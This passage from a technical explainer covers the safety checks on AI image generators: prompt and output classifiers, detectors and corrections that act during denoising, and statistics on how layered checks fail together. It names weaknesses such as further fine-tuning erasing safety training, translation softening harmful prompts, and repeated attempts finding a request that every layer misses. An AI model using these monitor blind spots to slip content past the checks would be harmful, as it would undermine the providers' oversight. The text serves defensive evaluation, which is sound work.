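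The protection may not last either. *SPQR* (Alam, Saadi and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven methods of building safety into a model by training the modified models further on harmless data, as a provider might do to add a style or a language. It did not test SafeText, but it did test AdvUnlearn, which also retrains the text encoder. After further training on general images, AdvUnlearn had the second-lowest score for retaining its safety, 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. The best method, RECE, scored 0.98. These scores are most useful as a ranking, because under the published formula a model whose safety had not changed would score 0.5. Image quality and the match between prompts and pictures usually improved, so a routine quality test would not reveal the loss of safety.

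### When the training images are clean

Filtering the generator's training images is another way to apply a policy before any request arrives. Friedrich and colleagues tested how well this works, and their results suggest that the text encoder causes some of the unsafe output that remains after filtering.

The researchers trained the same 1.2-billion-parameter generator on seven datasets, keeping all other training settings the same. The full collection had 7.94 million images, and a safety classifier called LlavaGuard flagged 96,000 of them (1.2%) as unsafe. The researchers removed the flagged images from one version and added copies of them to others, raising their share to as much as 9.6%. They also varied the size of the dataset while keeping either the share or the number of unsafe images constant.

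Each finished model generated images from 10,000 prompts, of which 9,000 aimed to produce unsafe images and 1,000 were safe. With no flagged images in the training data, 16.6% of the outputs were unsafe. That figure was 20.6% for the original collection, 25.5% when unsafe images made up 5% of the data, and 26.4% when they made up 9.6%. The share of unsafe images mattered more than their number. When the team put the same 96,000 unsafe images into a dataset of one million, unsafe outputs rose from the original collection's 20.6% to 26.2%.

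The 16.6% does not estimate what ordinary users would get. For the safe prompts, every model produced about 1% unsafe images, which Friedrich and colleagues attribute to classifier error. The 16.6% also depends on LlavaGuard's policy, because LlavaGuard both selected the training images and graded the outputs. Any unsafe images it missed would have stayed in the "clean" dataset.

To test the encoder's role, the team retrained the generator from scratch with two other encoders, CLIP and SafeCLIP. SafeCLIP is a version of CLIP that other researchers had trained to remove unsafe associations.

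| Text encoder | Unsafe outputs, filtered data (%) | Unsafe outputs, original data (%) |
|---|---|---|
| T5-Gemma (the default) | 16.6 | 20.6 |
| CLIP | 14.7 | 18.5 |
| SafeCLIP | 9.6 | 13.0 |

The fall from 16.6% to 9.6% reflects a change of encoder family, from T5-Gemma to SafeCLIP, as well as SafeCLIP's safety training. The fairer comparison is between CLIP and SafeCLIP, where unsafe outputs fell by about a third, from 14.7% to 9.6%. That is a larger improvement than Friedrich and colleagues got from filtering the images. They describe the 16.6% as a floor set mainly by the encoder, but more than half of it remained with SafeCLIP. Some of the remainder may come from the generator combining harmless things it has learned into something harmful.

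Filtering training images helped most with nudity and sexual content, where a model has to learn what something looks like. It made no consistent difference to hate or self-harm, which depend more on context. Filtering will therefore probably do little to help a provider enforce strict rules in those two areas.

The encoder is also hard to change because the generator learns to follow one encoder's embeddings, so the provider has to choose the encoder before training begins. SafeText avoids this problem by keeping the embeddings of safe prompts close to the originals. Like Alam and colleagues, Friedrich and colleagues found that further training can undo the benefit. After they trained the cleanest model on about 3,100 attractive images, none of which LlavaGuard had flagged, its share of unsafe outputs rose from 16.6% to 25.3%.

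### One monitor for prompts and pictures

OpenAI uses one safety monitor to judge prompts, uploads and finished images, rather than separate checks that share an embedding. The monitor can follow one written policy for all three, which makes it easier to add a rule. For Images 2.5, OpenAI adapted its policy on biological risks to images and had the monitor apply it to all inputs and outputs. With separate classifiers, the company would have had to train each one on the new rule and then check whether they applied it consistently.

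A monitor also doesn't depend on the generator's encoder. It works on words and pixels, so it can stay in place when the provider replaces the generator, whereas InGuard needs a newly trained classifier for each generator. The monitor's drawbacks are the compute needed to run a large model several times per request and the risk that it will interpret the prompt differently from the generator. That risk is smaller than with a prompt check alone, because the monitor also examines the finished picture.

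A single monitor can enforce some parts of a policy better than others. In OpenAI's test with prompts designed to provoke violations, an unsafe image reached the user for 0% of extremism prompts, 0.5% of sexual content prompts and 2.9% of wrongdoing prompts. These figures are for the complete system with the Sunburst model, and OpenAI cautions that the number of test prompts varied between categories. The results suggest that a provider should measure how well each rule is enforced, even when the same model enforces all of them.

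### Do shared checks have shared blind spots?

The main objection to sharing a representation is that if an encoder gives a harmful prompt nearly the same embedding as a harmless one, every check that uses the embedding will probably miss it. This matters less when the checks share the generator's own encoder, because the generator works only from the embedding. If the embedding lacks the harmful meaning, the picture will usually be harmless. A separate text check might catch the prompt, but it would usually be blocking a picture that didn't break the policy.

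The reply works only if the classifier uses everything in the embedding that the generator uses, which Latent Guard does not seem to do. In the comparison by Li and colleagues, it caught fewer than half as many unsafe prompts as the detector that used the generator's activations. The generator was evidently responding to something in those embeddings that Latent Guard had missed. In such a case, the encoder has preserved the relevant information, and a better classifier on the same embedding may help as much as a separate encoder would.

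Some generators also use more than one encoder. FLUX.1 has two, CLIP and T5, so a classifier that receives only the CLIP embedding can miss content that reaches the generator through T5. Qi and colleagues trained a separate version of SafeGuider for T5. An inventory of checks should therefore list every encoder and the check that covers it.

The objection is stronger for harms that the generator can depict without information about what makes them harmful. The generator can draw a newspaper page with an invented headline using only the wording and layout, so a classifier trained on its embeddings has no obvious source for the fact that the story is false. The classifier also has no obvious source for facts outside the prompt, such as a series of earlier requests from the same account. Rules that depend on such facts need a separate check with access to them.

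The reply doesn't hold for a shared monitor, because the generator doesn't depend on the monitor's representation. A monitor that doesn't recognize an obscure extremist symbol by name may also miss it in a picture, and the generator might still be able to draw it. OpenAI runs a separate language model before the monitor to give a second judgment on the request. The system card describes no such judgment on the finished image, where an independent check would add the most.

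A separate check is worth keeping if the extra violations it catches outweigh its drawbacks, such as false refusals. Suppose a service receives a million requests a day, of which 1,000 violate the policy, and its main check catches 950. A second check catches 25 of the remaining 50, so its incremental recall is 2.5%. If it also wrongly refuses 0.1% of the permissible requests, that adds about 1,000 false refusals a day, or 40 for each extra catch. Most providers would accept that trade-off to block sexual images of children, but few would accept it to block mildly gory fantasy art.

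The second check is therefore most useful for severe harms and for rules that need outside knowledge. It is also useful after the provider changes the encoder, while the classifier on the new embeddings is still unproven. For less severe grades, it can send the prompt to be corrected or examined more closely instead of refusing it. Its different encoder gives the provider an independent reading of the request, but it should always apply the same labels as the first check, because a different policy would bring back the kind of disagreement that Friedrich and colleagues found between their four classifiers.

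### Translating prompts before the check

A provider whose text check works best in English can translate every prompt into English first. All prompts then go through one classifier with one set of labels, and the provider doesn't need training examples in every language.

Translating a prompt before checking it can change its meaning. The French "nature morte" means "still life", but a clumsy translation is "dead nature", which could make a prompt for a bowl of fruit look suspicious. Slang and insults can lose their force in translation, so the check may receive a milder prompt than the user wrote. If the translator is a language model with its own safety training, it may soften a harmful prompt or refuse to translate it. The system should record a refused translation as a separate outcome and never treat it as an empty, harmless prompt. Translation also delays each request, and upgrading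 the translator can change verdicts even if the check stays the same.

The provider must also decide which text the generator should receive. If the generator receives the translation, it uses the same text as the check, but the picture may be worse. Translation could put English lettering on a bakery sign that the user wanted in French, and the names of local dishes or clothes may have no English equivalent.

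Translating foreign-language prompts into English also would not fix NSFW-T's false flags on Chicano English and African American Vernacular English, because those prompts are already in English.

A classifier on the generator's embedding can avoid the extra step. Many current encoders handle several languages, and the InGuard team trained its classifier on prompts in English and Chinese. The reported accuracy combines the two languages, so readers can't tell from it whether one language gets worse protection. A classifier still needs examples from each language it will serve, even if the encoder can handle that language.

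Translating prompts has an advantage over training the generator on new languages. Alam and colleagues trained their models further on harmless data in Arabic, Spanish, French and Hindi. The average score for retaining safety fell from 0.98 with general data to 0.74 for RECE, and from 0.94 to 0.57 for a related method, UCE. A service that translates prompts can leave the model's weights unchanged and avoid this loss.

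A service that has to rely on an English check is safest if it checks both the original prompt and the translation, and generates from the original. Checking the original can catch insults that the translation has softened, and checking the translation covers languages in which the check is weak. Blocking whenever either version looks unsafe would combine the false refusals of both, so it is better to send disagreements to a stronger multilingual model. Speakers of each language should then review a sample of that model's decisions, including refusals.

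## Checking and correcting the image while it is being made

A classifier on the embedding gives the same result for every image that a prompt might produce, and an output check can run only after the last denoising step.

A check during denoising falls between these two. Halfway through a run for the heron by the canal, the latent may already hold the rough shape of a jogger on the towpath. The provider can still stop the run or change the picture, whether the jogger came from the rewriter, the encoder or the starting noise.

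Ordinary image classifiers do not work on half-finished pictures. *FlowGuard* (Yang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested an open-source classifier, Falconsai, on pictures decoded at step 20 of 50. It flagged every picture from all nine generators, safe or unsafe. A check at this stage must either be trained to interpret noisy pictures, remove the noise first, or use some other signal from the generator.

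### Estimating the clean latent

To remove the noise, a check can use a prediction that the generator makes at every step anyway. Older diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion 1.4 predict the noise itself. Their developers describe a noisy latent as a mixture:

zₜ = √ᾱₜ · z₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε

Here z₀ is the clean latent, ε is the noise, and ᾱₜ is close to 0 when the latent is almost pure noise and close to 1 when it is almost clean. To find z₀, subtract the noise term from both sides and divide by √ᾱₜ. The check doesn't know the true noise, so it uses the generator's prediction, ε̂:

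ẑ₀ = (zₜ − √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε̂) / √ᾱₜ

Many newer models use flow matching. Their mixture is the one given earlier for Qwen-Image-2.0, here in the same notation as above:

zₜ = (1 − t)z₀ + tε

These models predict the velocity v, the rate at which the latent changes as t increases. Differentiating the mixture gives v = ε − z₀. Subtracting t times the velocity then leaves the clean latent:

zₜ − tv = (1 − t)z₀ + tε − tε + tz₀ = z₀

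With the generator's prediction v̂ in place of v, the estimate is

ẑ₀ = zₜ − t · v̂

Both estimates take only a little arithmetic. The second formula depends on which way time runs, so this needs checking when the formula is copied between codebases. *InGuard* puts noise at t = 0 and the clean latent at t = 1, so its version is zₜ + (1 − t)v̂. The wrong version would give a useless estimate without raising an error.

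### Why early checks are less reliable

The formula for noise prediction divides by √ᾱₜ, which magnifies errors. An error in ε̂ produces an error √(1 − ᾱₜ)/√ᾱₜ times as large in the clean latent. Early in the run, at ᾱₜ = 0.04, this factor is 0.98/0.2, or about 4.9. At ᾱₜ = 0.25 it is 0.87/0.5, or about 1.7, and at ᾱₜ = 0.81 it is about 0.5.

Suppose one number in the clean latent is 1, the noise added to it is 0.5, and the generator predicts noise of 0.4. The check then estimates the clean number as 1.49 at ᾱₜ = 0.04 and as 1.17 at ᾱₜ = 0.25.

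With flow matching, the formula doesn't amplify errors in v̂, because it multiplies them by t, which is never more than 1. But v̂ itself is less accurate early in the run, when the latent is nearly all noise. Many different pictures would fit the prompt at that point, and the generator's best prediction is roughly an average of them. The estimate therefore decodes to a blur, and no formula can recover details that the generator hasn't yet produced.

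How early a check can work depends on the generator. *EDGE-Shield* (Taniguchi, Shimizu and colleagues, 2026) tested the flow-matching estimate on two models. On Z-Image-Turbo, which takes nine steps, the estimate was good enough to identify characters and faces after the first step. Without it, detection was no better than chance for the first three steps. On Qwen-Image, which takes 50 steps, the estimate helped noticeably only between steps 20 and 30. The estimate probably works earlier on Z-Image-Turbo because that model has to get close to the finished picture in very few steps. A provider should therefore test each generator to decide at which step to check, and test again when a faster version replaces it.

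### Four signals from a run in progress

The four detectors in the table use different signals, which affects how much work each new generator requires. The last is the method by Li and colleagues that outperformed the prompt checks in the earlier comparison.

| Detector | Signal | When it gives a verdict | Generators tested | New training for each generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InGuard | The estimated clean latent | After 4 of 9, 5 of 10 or 9 of 20 steps | 5 | The detector |
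| FlowGuard | A small picture decoded from the noisy latent | After 20 of 50 steps in the main test | 9 | A small decoder |
| EDGE-Shield | Similarity between the estimated picture and reference pictures | After 1 of 9 or 25 of 50 steps | 2 | None |
| Li and colleagues | The effect of the prompt on the generator's activations | After 15 of 50 steps | 5 | A classifier for each kind of harm |

*InGuard* classifies the estimated latent without decoding it into a picture. It adapts an image classifier with 88.6 million parameters by replacing the first layer to accept latents instead of three color channels. In the first round of training, the network received the latents of ordinary photographs and learned to match the features that an unmodified copy of the classifier computed from the photographs themselves. In the second, it learned to recognize pornography, gore and the five restricted characters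 in latents from real runs.

The first round helps most when labeled examples are scarce. On Z-Image-Turbo, it raised the detector's F1 score by 3.6 points with 5,000 examples and by 0.8 points with 50,000. F1 combines the share of unsafe cases caught with the share of flags that are correct. The finished detectors scored 0.3 to 1.7 points lower than a similar classifier run on completed images. The Z-Image-Turbo detector caught 95.6% of unsafe cases and wrongly flagged 9.4% of safe ones.

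FlowGuard works directly on the noisy latent. It replaces the generator's decoder with one linear formula, x̂ = Wzₜ + b, where W and b are fitted in advance and then fixed. The formula produces a blurry picture of 128 by 128 pixels, and a filter then removes the fine detail, which is mostly noise at this stage. One image classifier checks these pictures for every generator. Yang and colleagues trained it first on nearly finished pictures and then on noisier ones.

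To add a generator, a provider only needs to fit a new linear decoder, which can take as few as 100 pairs of latents and pictures and no safety labels. This is FlowGuard's best feature for consistent enforcement, because one classifier applies the same definition of unsafe to every model. But its accuracy varies between generators. On the five generators in its training data, it caught 88% to 94% of unsafe images. On four others, it caught 87% for Qwen-Image and 85% for Z-Image, but only 66% for Stable Diffusion XL and 65% for Stable Diffusion 3.5. The published precision figures and test set sizes imply that it flagged between 8% and 28% of safe images, depending on the generator, which is far too many for a check that ends the run.

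FlowGuard's speed claims also call for some caution. Yang and colleagues report that the linear decoder reduces decoding time from 8.1 seconds to 0.2, but EDGE-Shield completes a denoising step, a full decoding and a comparison with its references in 0.45 seconds on the same type of graphics processor. Although the generators differ, decoding one image clearly doesn't usually take 8.1 seconds.

EDGE-Shield enforces rules about particular people and characters. The provider supplies a reference picture of each one, and an image encoder turns these into embeddings in advance. During generation, the system decodes the estimated clean latent into a picture, computes its embedding and finds the most similar reference. It stops the run if the similarity exceeds a threshold. Protecting a newly famous person requires one more picture and no training. The time per request hardly changed as the number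 of references grew to 140.

Taniguchi and colleagues measured accuracy with ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen violating picture scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one (0.5 is chance). They compared EDGE-Shield with the best competing method, a vision-language model that checked finished pictures against the references. On Z-Image-Turbo, EDGE-Shield scored 0.86 after the first step and took 0.45 seconds, while the competing method scored 0.84 and took 2.4 seconds. On Qwen-Image, EDGE-Shield scored 0.84 after step 25 and took 12.1 seconds, while the competing method scored 0.83 and took 23.1 seconds. EDGE-Shield's accuracy on Z-Image-Turbo varied by content, from 0.99 for one collection of faces and characters to 0.83 to 0.85 for another and only 0.65 for artistic styles.

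The harmless pictures in this test came from unrelated prompts, which makes them easy to tell apart from the references. A fairer test for a service would include lookalikes, such as a generic cartoon mouse or an ordinary woman who resembles an actress.

Li and colleagues' detector uses the generator's activations instead of reconstructing a picture. It relies on classifier-free guidance, in which the generator makes two predictions at every step, one with the prompt and one without, and exaggerates the difference so that the picture follows the prompt more closely. The detector takes one layer's activations from both predictions and subtracts one set from the other. At steps 5, 10 and 15, it records the average difference and the typical size of the difference for each channel. A simple linear classifier turns these numbers into a risk score. Li and colleagues set the threshold using a separate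 set of 200 safe prompts.

The results also show that deciding too soon causes more false alarms. At step 5, the detector could already catch 88% of nudity prompts and 85% of violence prompts with a threshold that flagged 5% of harmless ones, but that threshold was adjusted on the test prompts. With thresholds fixed in advance, as a real service would need, the step 5 detector flagged 15.9% of harmless prompts. Using all three steps reduced this to 4.2%.

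On harmless prompts that closely resemble forbidden ones, the detector flagged 5.3% with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 8.3% with Stable Diffusion 3.5. It was trained on 200 prompts from the same benchmark, so it is likely to do worse on unfamiliar prompts. The detector also learns from labels on prompts rather than pictures so, like a prompt check, it may stop a run that would have produced a harmless image. Some fast generators save time by skipping the prediction made without the prompt, so they don't produce the signal this method needs.

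### What stopping early saves

Developers of these detectors emphasize the computation they save. *InGuard* avoids 50% to 55.6% of the denoising steps on requests that it stops midway, though this figure leaves out the time the detector itself takes. Li and colleagues measured the running time and found that stopping after step 15 of 50 shortened it by 61% to 72%.

These savings apply only to the requests that the detector stops, which are rare in most services. In the earlier example, 1,000 of a million daily requests violate the policy. Stopping all 1,000 halfway saves as much computation as generating 500 images, or 0.05% of the day's work. The detector also has to run on nearly all of the other 999,000 requests, and could easily use more computation than it saves. The savings matter more to a provider under heavy attack, but the better reason to check midway is that the provider can still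 correct the picture.

If a check wrongly stops a run midway, there is also no finished picture for anyone to review. A provider could stop a run immediately only when the score is very high, and let doubtful runs finish so that the output check can judge the full-quality images. This takes more computation for a small number of requests but leads to fewer false refusals.

### Correcting the embedding before denoising

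In *InGuard*, a component called SAGE corrects the embeddings of risky prompts before the first image-generation step. It selects the embeddings that match the predicted risk from a set covering 34 forbidden concepts in English and Chinese. Together, the selected embeddings define the directions that SAGE removes from the prompt's embedding.

SAGE then has to find out which words carry the forbidden meaning. It replaces one word at a time, encodes the prompt again and measures how much of the new embedding lies outside the forbidden directions. If replacing a word leaves more outside than replacing the other words does, that word is probably responsible. The ratio r compares each word's result with the average for the others, and SAGE uses it to decide how strongly to change the word's vector:

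p̃ = (1 − γ)p + γp̂, with γ = σ((r − 1 − α)/τ)

Here p is the original vector and p̂ is a version without the forbidden directions. The S-shaped function σ runs from 0 to 1, α sets the threshold, and τ controls how sharply the correction grows. If α and τ are both 0.05, a word with a ratio of 1.10 gets γ = 0.73, so its vector receives 73% of the full correction. SAFREE, an older method, uses a hard threshold, so a tiny difference in the ratio can switch the correction from none to full.

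On flagged prompts that had produced unsafe pictures, SAGE made the picture safe in 30% of cases on HunyuanImage-2.1 and up to 68% on FLUX.2-klein, compared with 21% to 58% for SAFREE. On harmless prompts that had been flagged, SAGE changed the picture's meaning in 1.2% to 7.5% of cases, compared with 2.6% to 10.0% for SAFREE. SAGE is clearly better, but about a third of the unsafe pictures remained unsafe even on the best model, so it depends on the latent detector to catch its failures. SAGE also has to encode the prompt once for every word, which could add noticeable delay for long rewritten prompts, though the team did not measure this.

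### InGuard as a complete system

The team tested the prompt classifier, SAGE and the latent detector together on 10,000 prompts from its own RevGen test set. Across the five generators, 97.9% to 98.8% of requests ended safely, compared with 44% to 57% without any checks. A conventional system with a separate prompt classifier and an output check was about equally safe, at 97.0% to 98.8%.

A blocked request counts as safe in these figures, and many requests would have produced safe pictures anyway. The published rates imply that *InGuard* blocked or successfully corrected roughly 96% to 98% of the requests that would otherwise have produced unsafe pictures. This is closer to recall as defined earlier, although it includes corrections as well as blocks.

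InGuard's main advantage was that it disturbed fewer harmless requests. It blocked or noticeably altered 2.6% to 4.5% of them, compared with 9.3% to 10.6% for the conventional system. However, the team set InGuard's thresholds separately for each generator, while the conventional system used one fixed set and could only refuse requests. Better thresholds for the conventional system might have narrowed the gap.

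The figures for harmless requests also exclude every risky prompt that happened to produce a safe picture. One example is the stage duel without blood, which many users would consider a mistake to refuse. This exclusion probably explains why, on Z-Image-Turbo, the latent detector alone wrongly flagged 9.4% of safe cases but the complete system disturbed only 2.6%. The detector's figure presumably includes these pictures. Anyone comparing InGuard with another system would need both numbers.

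### Correcting the picture as it forms

Meng, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Safety Tax*, correct the generator's prediction at every step. Their method, SafePatch, adds a second network alongside an unmodified generator:

ε̃ = ε̂ + S

Here ε̂ is the generator's predicted noise and S is the correction. The second network starts as a copy of the first half of the generator, so it already processes latents the same way. The layers connecting it to the generator start at zero and have no effect until training changes them.

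The training data pairs unsafe prompts with safe pictures. For each pair, a language model changes only the offending words in the prompt, and the generator makes a picture from the new version. Automatic tools and human reviewers then discard pictures that lose anything else from the original. The network also receives an instruction, such as to add clothes to a person, and learns where in the picture to apply it. It learns to do nothing when a request is harmless by training on ordinary photographs with captions.

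On Stable Diffusion 1.4, SafePatch reduced the share of unsafe images from 27% to 7% on I2P, the general prompt collection mentioned earlier. The next best method, SafeGen, reached 11%. SafePatch did best on shocking content, where the share fell from 37% to 8%, and worst on hate, where it fell from 23% to 12%. It removed 94% of nudity, only slightly more than the 93% removed by two older methods. Meng and colleagues also report that SafePatch preserved image quality and how well the images matched their prompts.

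SafePatch runs an extra network at every step of every request, which adds computation even when the request is harmless. It also corrects images without first deciding whether they break a rule, so, like the retrained encoder in SafeText, it gives the provider no verdict to record.

GuardPaint waits until the picture is nearly complete and repaints only the unsafe parts. Dhoot, Dhiman and colleagues (2026), in *GuardPaint*, found that recognizable structure usually appears after 70% to 80% of the denoising, so earlier checks waste effort on noise. At the chosen steps, the system decodes the latent and a classifier called the auditor looks for nudity and violence. If it finds either, it marks the region, and an inpainting model (one that fills in a selected part of a picture) produces five replacements. The system scores each one as follows:

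u = max(S − S₀ − 0.01, 0) × B

S is the auditor's safety score for the replacement, S₀ is its score for the original, and B is the auditor's confidence that the unsafe content has gone. If the replacement's quality or match with the prompt falls below a threshold, u is zero. If the original scores 0.30 and a replacement scores 0.80 with a confidence of 0.9, then u is 0.49 × 0.9, or 0.44. The system inserts the replacement with the highest u into the latent and continues denoising.

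If all five replacements score zero, the system keeps the original picture, including its unsafe region. This protects picture quality but is the wrong default for a safety check. A provider would need to block the picture at that point or rely on an output check to block it.

The auditor is also the weakest part. On held-out images, it recognized 89% of those with violence but only 78% of those with nudity, and it misclassified 3% of safe images. Because the same auditor finds the problem and judges the repair, an unsafe replacement that it classifies as safe will pass both checks.

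Dhoot and colleagues tested GuardPaint on four generators, including Stable Diffusion 1.5 and FLUX.1-dev, and report fewer harmful images with little loss of quality. A harmless request needs one run of the auditor at each chosen step. Pictures that need repair take much more computation. A picture with one unsafe region needs six runs of the auditor and five of the inpainting model, and one with two regions needs 11 and 10, plus the work of putting the repair back into the latent.

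GuardPaint seems the most suitable of the three approaches for the medieval battlefield because it can cover the wounds and leave the armies unchanged. SAGE has to act before anyone knows where the wounds will be, or whether there will be any. But repainting, like correcting the prompt, can't replace blocking when the picture's whole subject is harmful or the harm is in the wording of a headline.

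### When corrections conflict

A picture can contain more than one kind of harm, and steering away from one may steer toward another. For example, SAGE sometimes replaces gore with a professional medical scene. If the prompt also has sexual content, the medical scene could make the generator more likely to show a naked body.

Two corrections that each work alone can largely cancel when added together. For example, if the correction for nudity is (1, 0) and the correction for gore is (−0.8, 0.6), both have length 1 but point in largely opposite directions. Their sum, (0.2, 0.6), moves the latent only 0.2 in the direction of each correction, so it barely works for either harm. Making the sum five times larger would restore both corrections, but it would also push the picture much further in a direction that neither needed.

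Researchers presented CASG, a category-aware remedy, at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2026. According to *InGuard*, CASG selects the guidance that fits the category of harm as denoising proceeds, and it works with corrections to either the text or the latent. In the example, a picture with nudity but no gore would get the full correction of (1, 0). If both harms were present, correcting only the nudity would move the latent 0.8 in the wrong direction for gore. CASG would have to change its choice of category during the run, and the image would still need a check afterwards.

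SAGE handles this problem more crudely. When a prompt has several risks, it removes the forbidden directions for all of them, so the corrections can't cancel out, but it may also remove more harmless meaning. It sets its threshold by a fixed order of priority: pornography, then gore, then characters. The InGuard team acknowledges that this is only a routing rule and does not resolve conflicts. The classifier also names only one restricted character per prompt, so if someone asks for Elsa and SpongeBob together, SAGE corrects for one and leaves the other to the latent detector.

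### Who can use these methods

All of these methods need access to the generator's internals. FlowGuard needs only the latents during a run, plus some finished pictures to fit its decoder. EDGE-Shield and InGuard's latent detector also need the predicted velocity or noise. Li and colleagues' method needs activations from a particular layer. SAGE has to change the text embedding, GuardPaint has to change the latent, and SafePatch needs the generator's weights to make its copy. A company that buys images through an API usually gets none of this access. It can check prompts and finished pictures, but only the provider can check or correct a run in progress.

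Each method's results come from its own developers, who also chose the test sets and the competing methods. The closest thing to an outside test is by Li and colleagues, who ran two earlier detectors, IGD and Wukong, on five generators. At a 5% false-flag rate, IGD caught 76% to 91% of unsafe prompts and Wukong caught 76% to 87%. Both did worse on Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Z-Image than on the older Stable Diffusion 1.4. Li and colleagues were promoting a rival method and had to adapt the two detectors to some of the newer designs, so the drop may partly reflect the adaptation. Even so, a provider should repeat the test on its own generator before relying on results from an older one.

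## Combining the layers and measuring what each one adds

A service can check the prompt, the half-finished latent and the finished picture. Developers often estimate the combined benefit of these checks by multiplying their miss rates, which is correct only if the misses are independent. In that case, if one check misses 20% of violating requests and another misses 10%, only 2% should get past both. If the two checks tend to miss the same requests, far more can get through.

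### When both checks miss

Suppose a service receives 1,000 violating requests and its prompt check misses 200 of them. The image check has to catch those 200, so the share that gets past both checks is

P(both miss) = P(prompt check misses) × P(image check misses | prompt check misses)

The vertical bar means "given that". If the misses are unrelated, the image check misses 10% of these 200 requests, just as it misses 10% of all 1,000. Then 20 get through, and the formula becomes 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. But the 200 are not a random sample, because the prompt check has already missed them. If the image check misses 30% of them, 60 get through. In the worst case, all 100 of the image check's misses are among the 200, so the prompt check adds nothing.

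A provider therefore needs the conditional rate. Separate recall figures for each check are not enough to calculate it, so the provider has to run both checks on the same cases.

Two checks that have nothing in common can still miss the same requests more often than multiplying their miss rates would suggest, because some requests are harder than others. Suppose that, of 1,000 requests, 500 are easy and each check misses 2% of them, while the other 500 are hard and each check misses 20%. Within each half, the two checks' misses are unrelated. Each check misses 110 requests, or 11%, so multiplying the two rates gives about 12 joint misses. The actual number is about 20, nearly all from the hard half.

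How much each check adds also depends on the kind of harm. In Darapaneni and colleagues' example of a text assistant, which uses invented detection rates, the input filter barely helps against harmful instructions in documents retrieved later, because it never receives those documents. Likewise, a prompt check can't catch anything a rewriter adds afterward, so the joint miss rate for those additions is the image check's miss rate. A provider should count joint misses separately for each kind of harm, since an average can look fine even when one category depends on a single check.

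### What each check caught in ChatGPT Images 2.0

OpenAI published enough about Images 2.0 to do this calculation. The company generated 3,112 images from prompts designed to provoke violations, and a grading model judged each image ten times. The consensus of those judgments was that 685 images broke the policy. OpenAI then measured how many of those 685 each check would have caught on its own, regardless of which would have acted first in the live service.

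OpenAI repeated the test in thinking mode, in which the model reasons about the request and can search the web before making the picture. This mode produced so few violating images that OpenAI ran the prompts again to collect more. The total was 6,944 images, 464 of them violating. In the table, an asterisk marks numbers calculated from OpenAI's figures.

| Violating images | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
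|---|---|---|
| Total | 685 | 464 |
| Caught by the prompt check | 529 (77.2%) | 222 (47.8%) |
| Caught by the image check | 598 (87.3%) | 357 (76.9%) |
| Caught by both* | 469 | 173 |
| Caught by the image check alone* | 129 | 184 |
| Caught by the prompt check alone | 60 | 49 |
| Missed by both | 27 | 58 |
| Missed by both if the misses were unrelated* | 20 | 56 |

In standard mode, the prompt check caught 529 of the 685 images and the image check caught 598. Both checks caught 469 of these, while the prompt check alone caught 60 and the image check alone caught 129. The prompt check therefore missed 156 images (22.8%) and the image check missed 87 (12.7%). If these misses were independent, both checks would miss about 2.9% of the images, or about 20, but they actually both missed 27.

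The conditional rates are also close to the overall rates. In standard mode, the prompt check missed 31% of the 87 images that the image check missed, compared with 22.8% overall. In thinking mode, the figures are 54.2% and 52.2%. The two checks' misses were therefore only weakly related on these prompts. The seven extra images in standard mode are borderline evidence of a connection, because chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in 20.

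The prompt check caught 77.2% of the violating images in standard mode, but its incremental recall was only 8.8% because the image check also caught most of those images. The prompt check is still worth having, because without it the number of undetected images would rise from 27 to 87. Without the image check, the number would rise to 156.

Thinking mode produced violating images in 6.7% of attempts, compared with 22.0% in standard mode. OpenAI attributes the lower rate to training that teaches the model to turn a harmful request into a safe picture. But the checks caught a smaller share of the violating images in thinking mode, so undetected ones made up almost the same share of all images, 0.84% compared with 0.87% in standard mode. If the checks had missed 3.9% of violating images in thinking mode, as they did in standard mode, 18 would have got through instead of 58.

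The generator's own training may therefore be removing many of the cases that the checks would have caught anyway. Or thinking mode may make different kinds of pictures, which are harder to judge for other reasons. The published figures don't separate these explanations, but they do give a provider reason to remeasure its checks after making the generator safer, because the old recall figures may no longer apply.

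### Why the real dependence could be stronger

The test counts only the violating images that the grader recognized. Ten judgments reduce random errors, but not mistakes the grader makes every time. If it misses the same kinds of violations as the image check, some joint misses will be among the 2,427 standard-mode images it accepted. If it was wrong about 30 of those, roughly one in 80, and both checks missed the same 30, joint misses would rise from 27 to 57, while multiplying the checks' miss rates would still predict only about 30. Combined recall would fall from 96.1% to 92.0%.

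An error rate like that is plausible. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) compared an automated grader with a human reviewer on 618 responses from language models. The grader caught only 69% of the responses the reviewer considered harmful. They deliberately chose difficult cases, so the grader's usual recall should be higher. The grader also declined to judge 240 of about 8,000 responses, and a second grader found 167 of those harmful. A grading model that declines to judge a gory picture would create the same problem, so a provider should never count a refusal as a safe result.

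OpenAI's figures also describe a fixed set of prompts. Someone determined to get a forbidden picture can keep trying until every layer misses the same request, even if such joint misses are rare on average. In standard mode, 0.87% of the test images were violating and undetected. If each attempt independently had that chance of success, 100 attempts would have about a 58% chance of producing at least one such image.

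### How text safeguards fail together

Research on language models has examined more directly what makes checks fail together. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, studied checks on actions that AI agents propose, such as deleting a database. The test had 560 actions that the checks should have blocked. One check used 174 fixed rules to search the text of an action for particular patterns, and the others were language models acting as judges.

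The table compares two of Yang's pairs with OpenAI's. The predictions for OpenAI's checks are arithmetic.

| Pair of checks | Each misses (%) | Both miss, predicted (%) | Both miss, measured (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang: fixed rules and a language model | 13.4 and 10.5 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Yang: two language models | 10.5 and 10.5 | 1.1 | 5.2 |
| OpenAI: prompt and image checks, standard mode | 22.8 and 12.7 | 2.9 | 3.9 |
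| OpenAI: prompt and image checks, thinking mode | 52.2 and 23.1 | 12.0 | 12.5 |

The two language models missed the same action almost five times as often as multiplying predicts. To express this more intuitively, Yang calculates how many unrelated checks would give the measured result:

n = ln P(both miss) / ln g

Here g is the geometric mean of the two miss rates (the square root of their product). If the misses are unrelated, n is 2. For pairs of language models, n was between 1.2 and 1.6, so the second model added roughly a quarter to a half as much as an unrelated check would. For pairs with the fixed rules, n was between 1.8 and 2.1. The same formula gives about 1.8 for OpenAI's pair in standard mode and 2.0 in thinking mode. The lowest possible n depends on how much the two miss rates differ. For OpenAI's pair, it is about 1.2 in standard mode and 1.4 in thinking mode.

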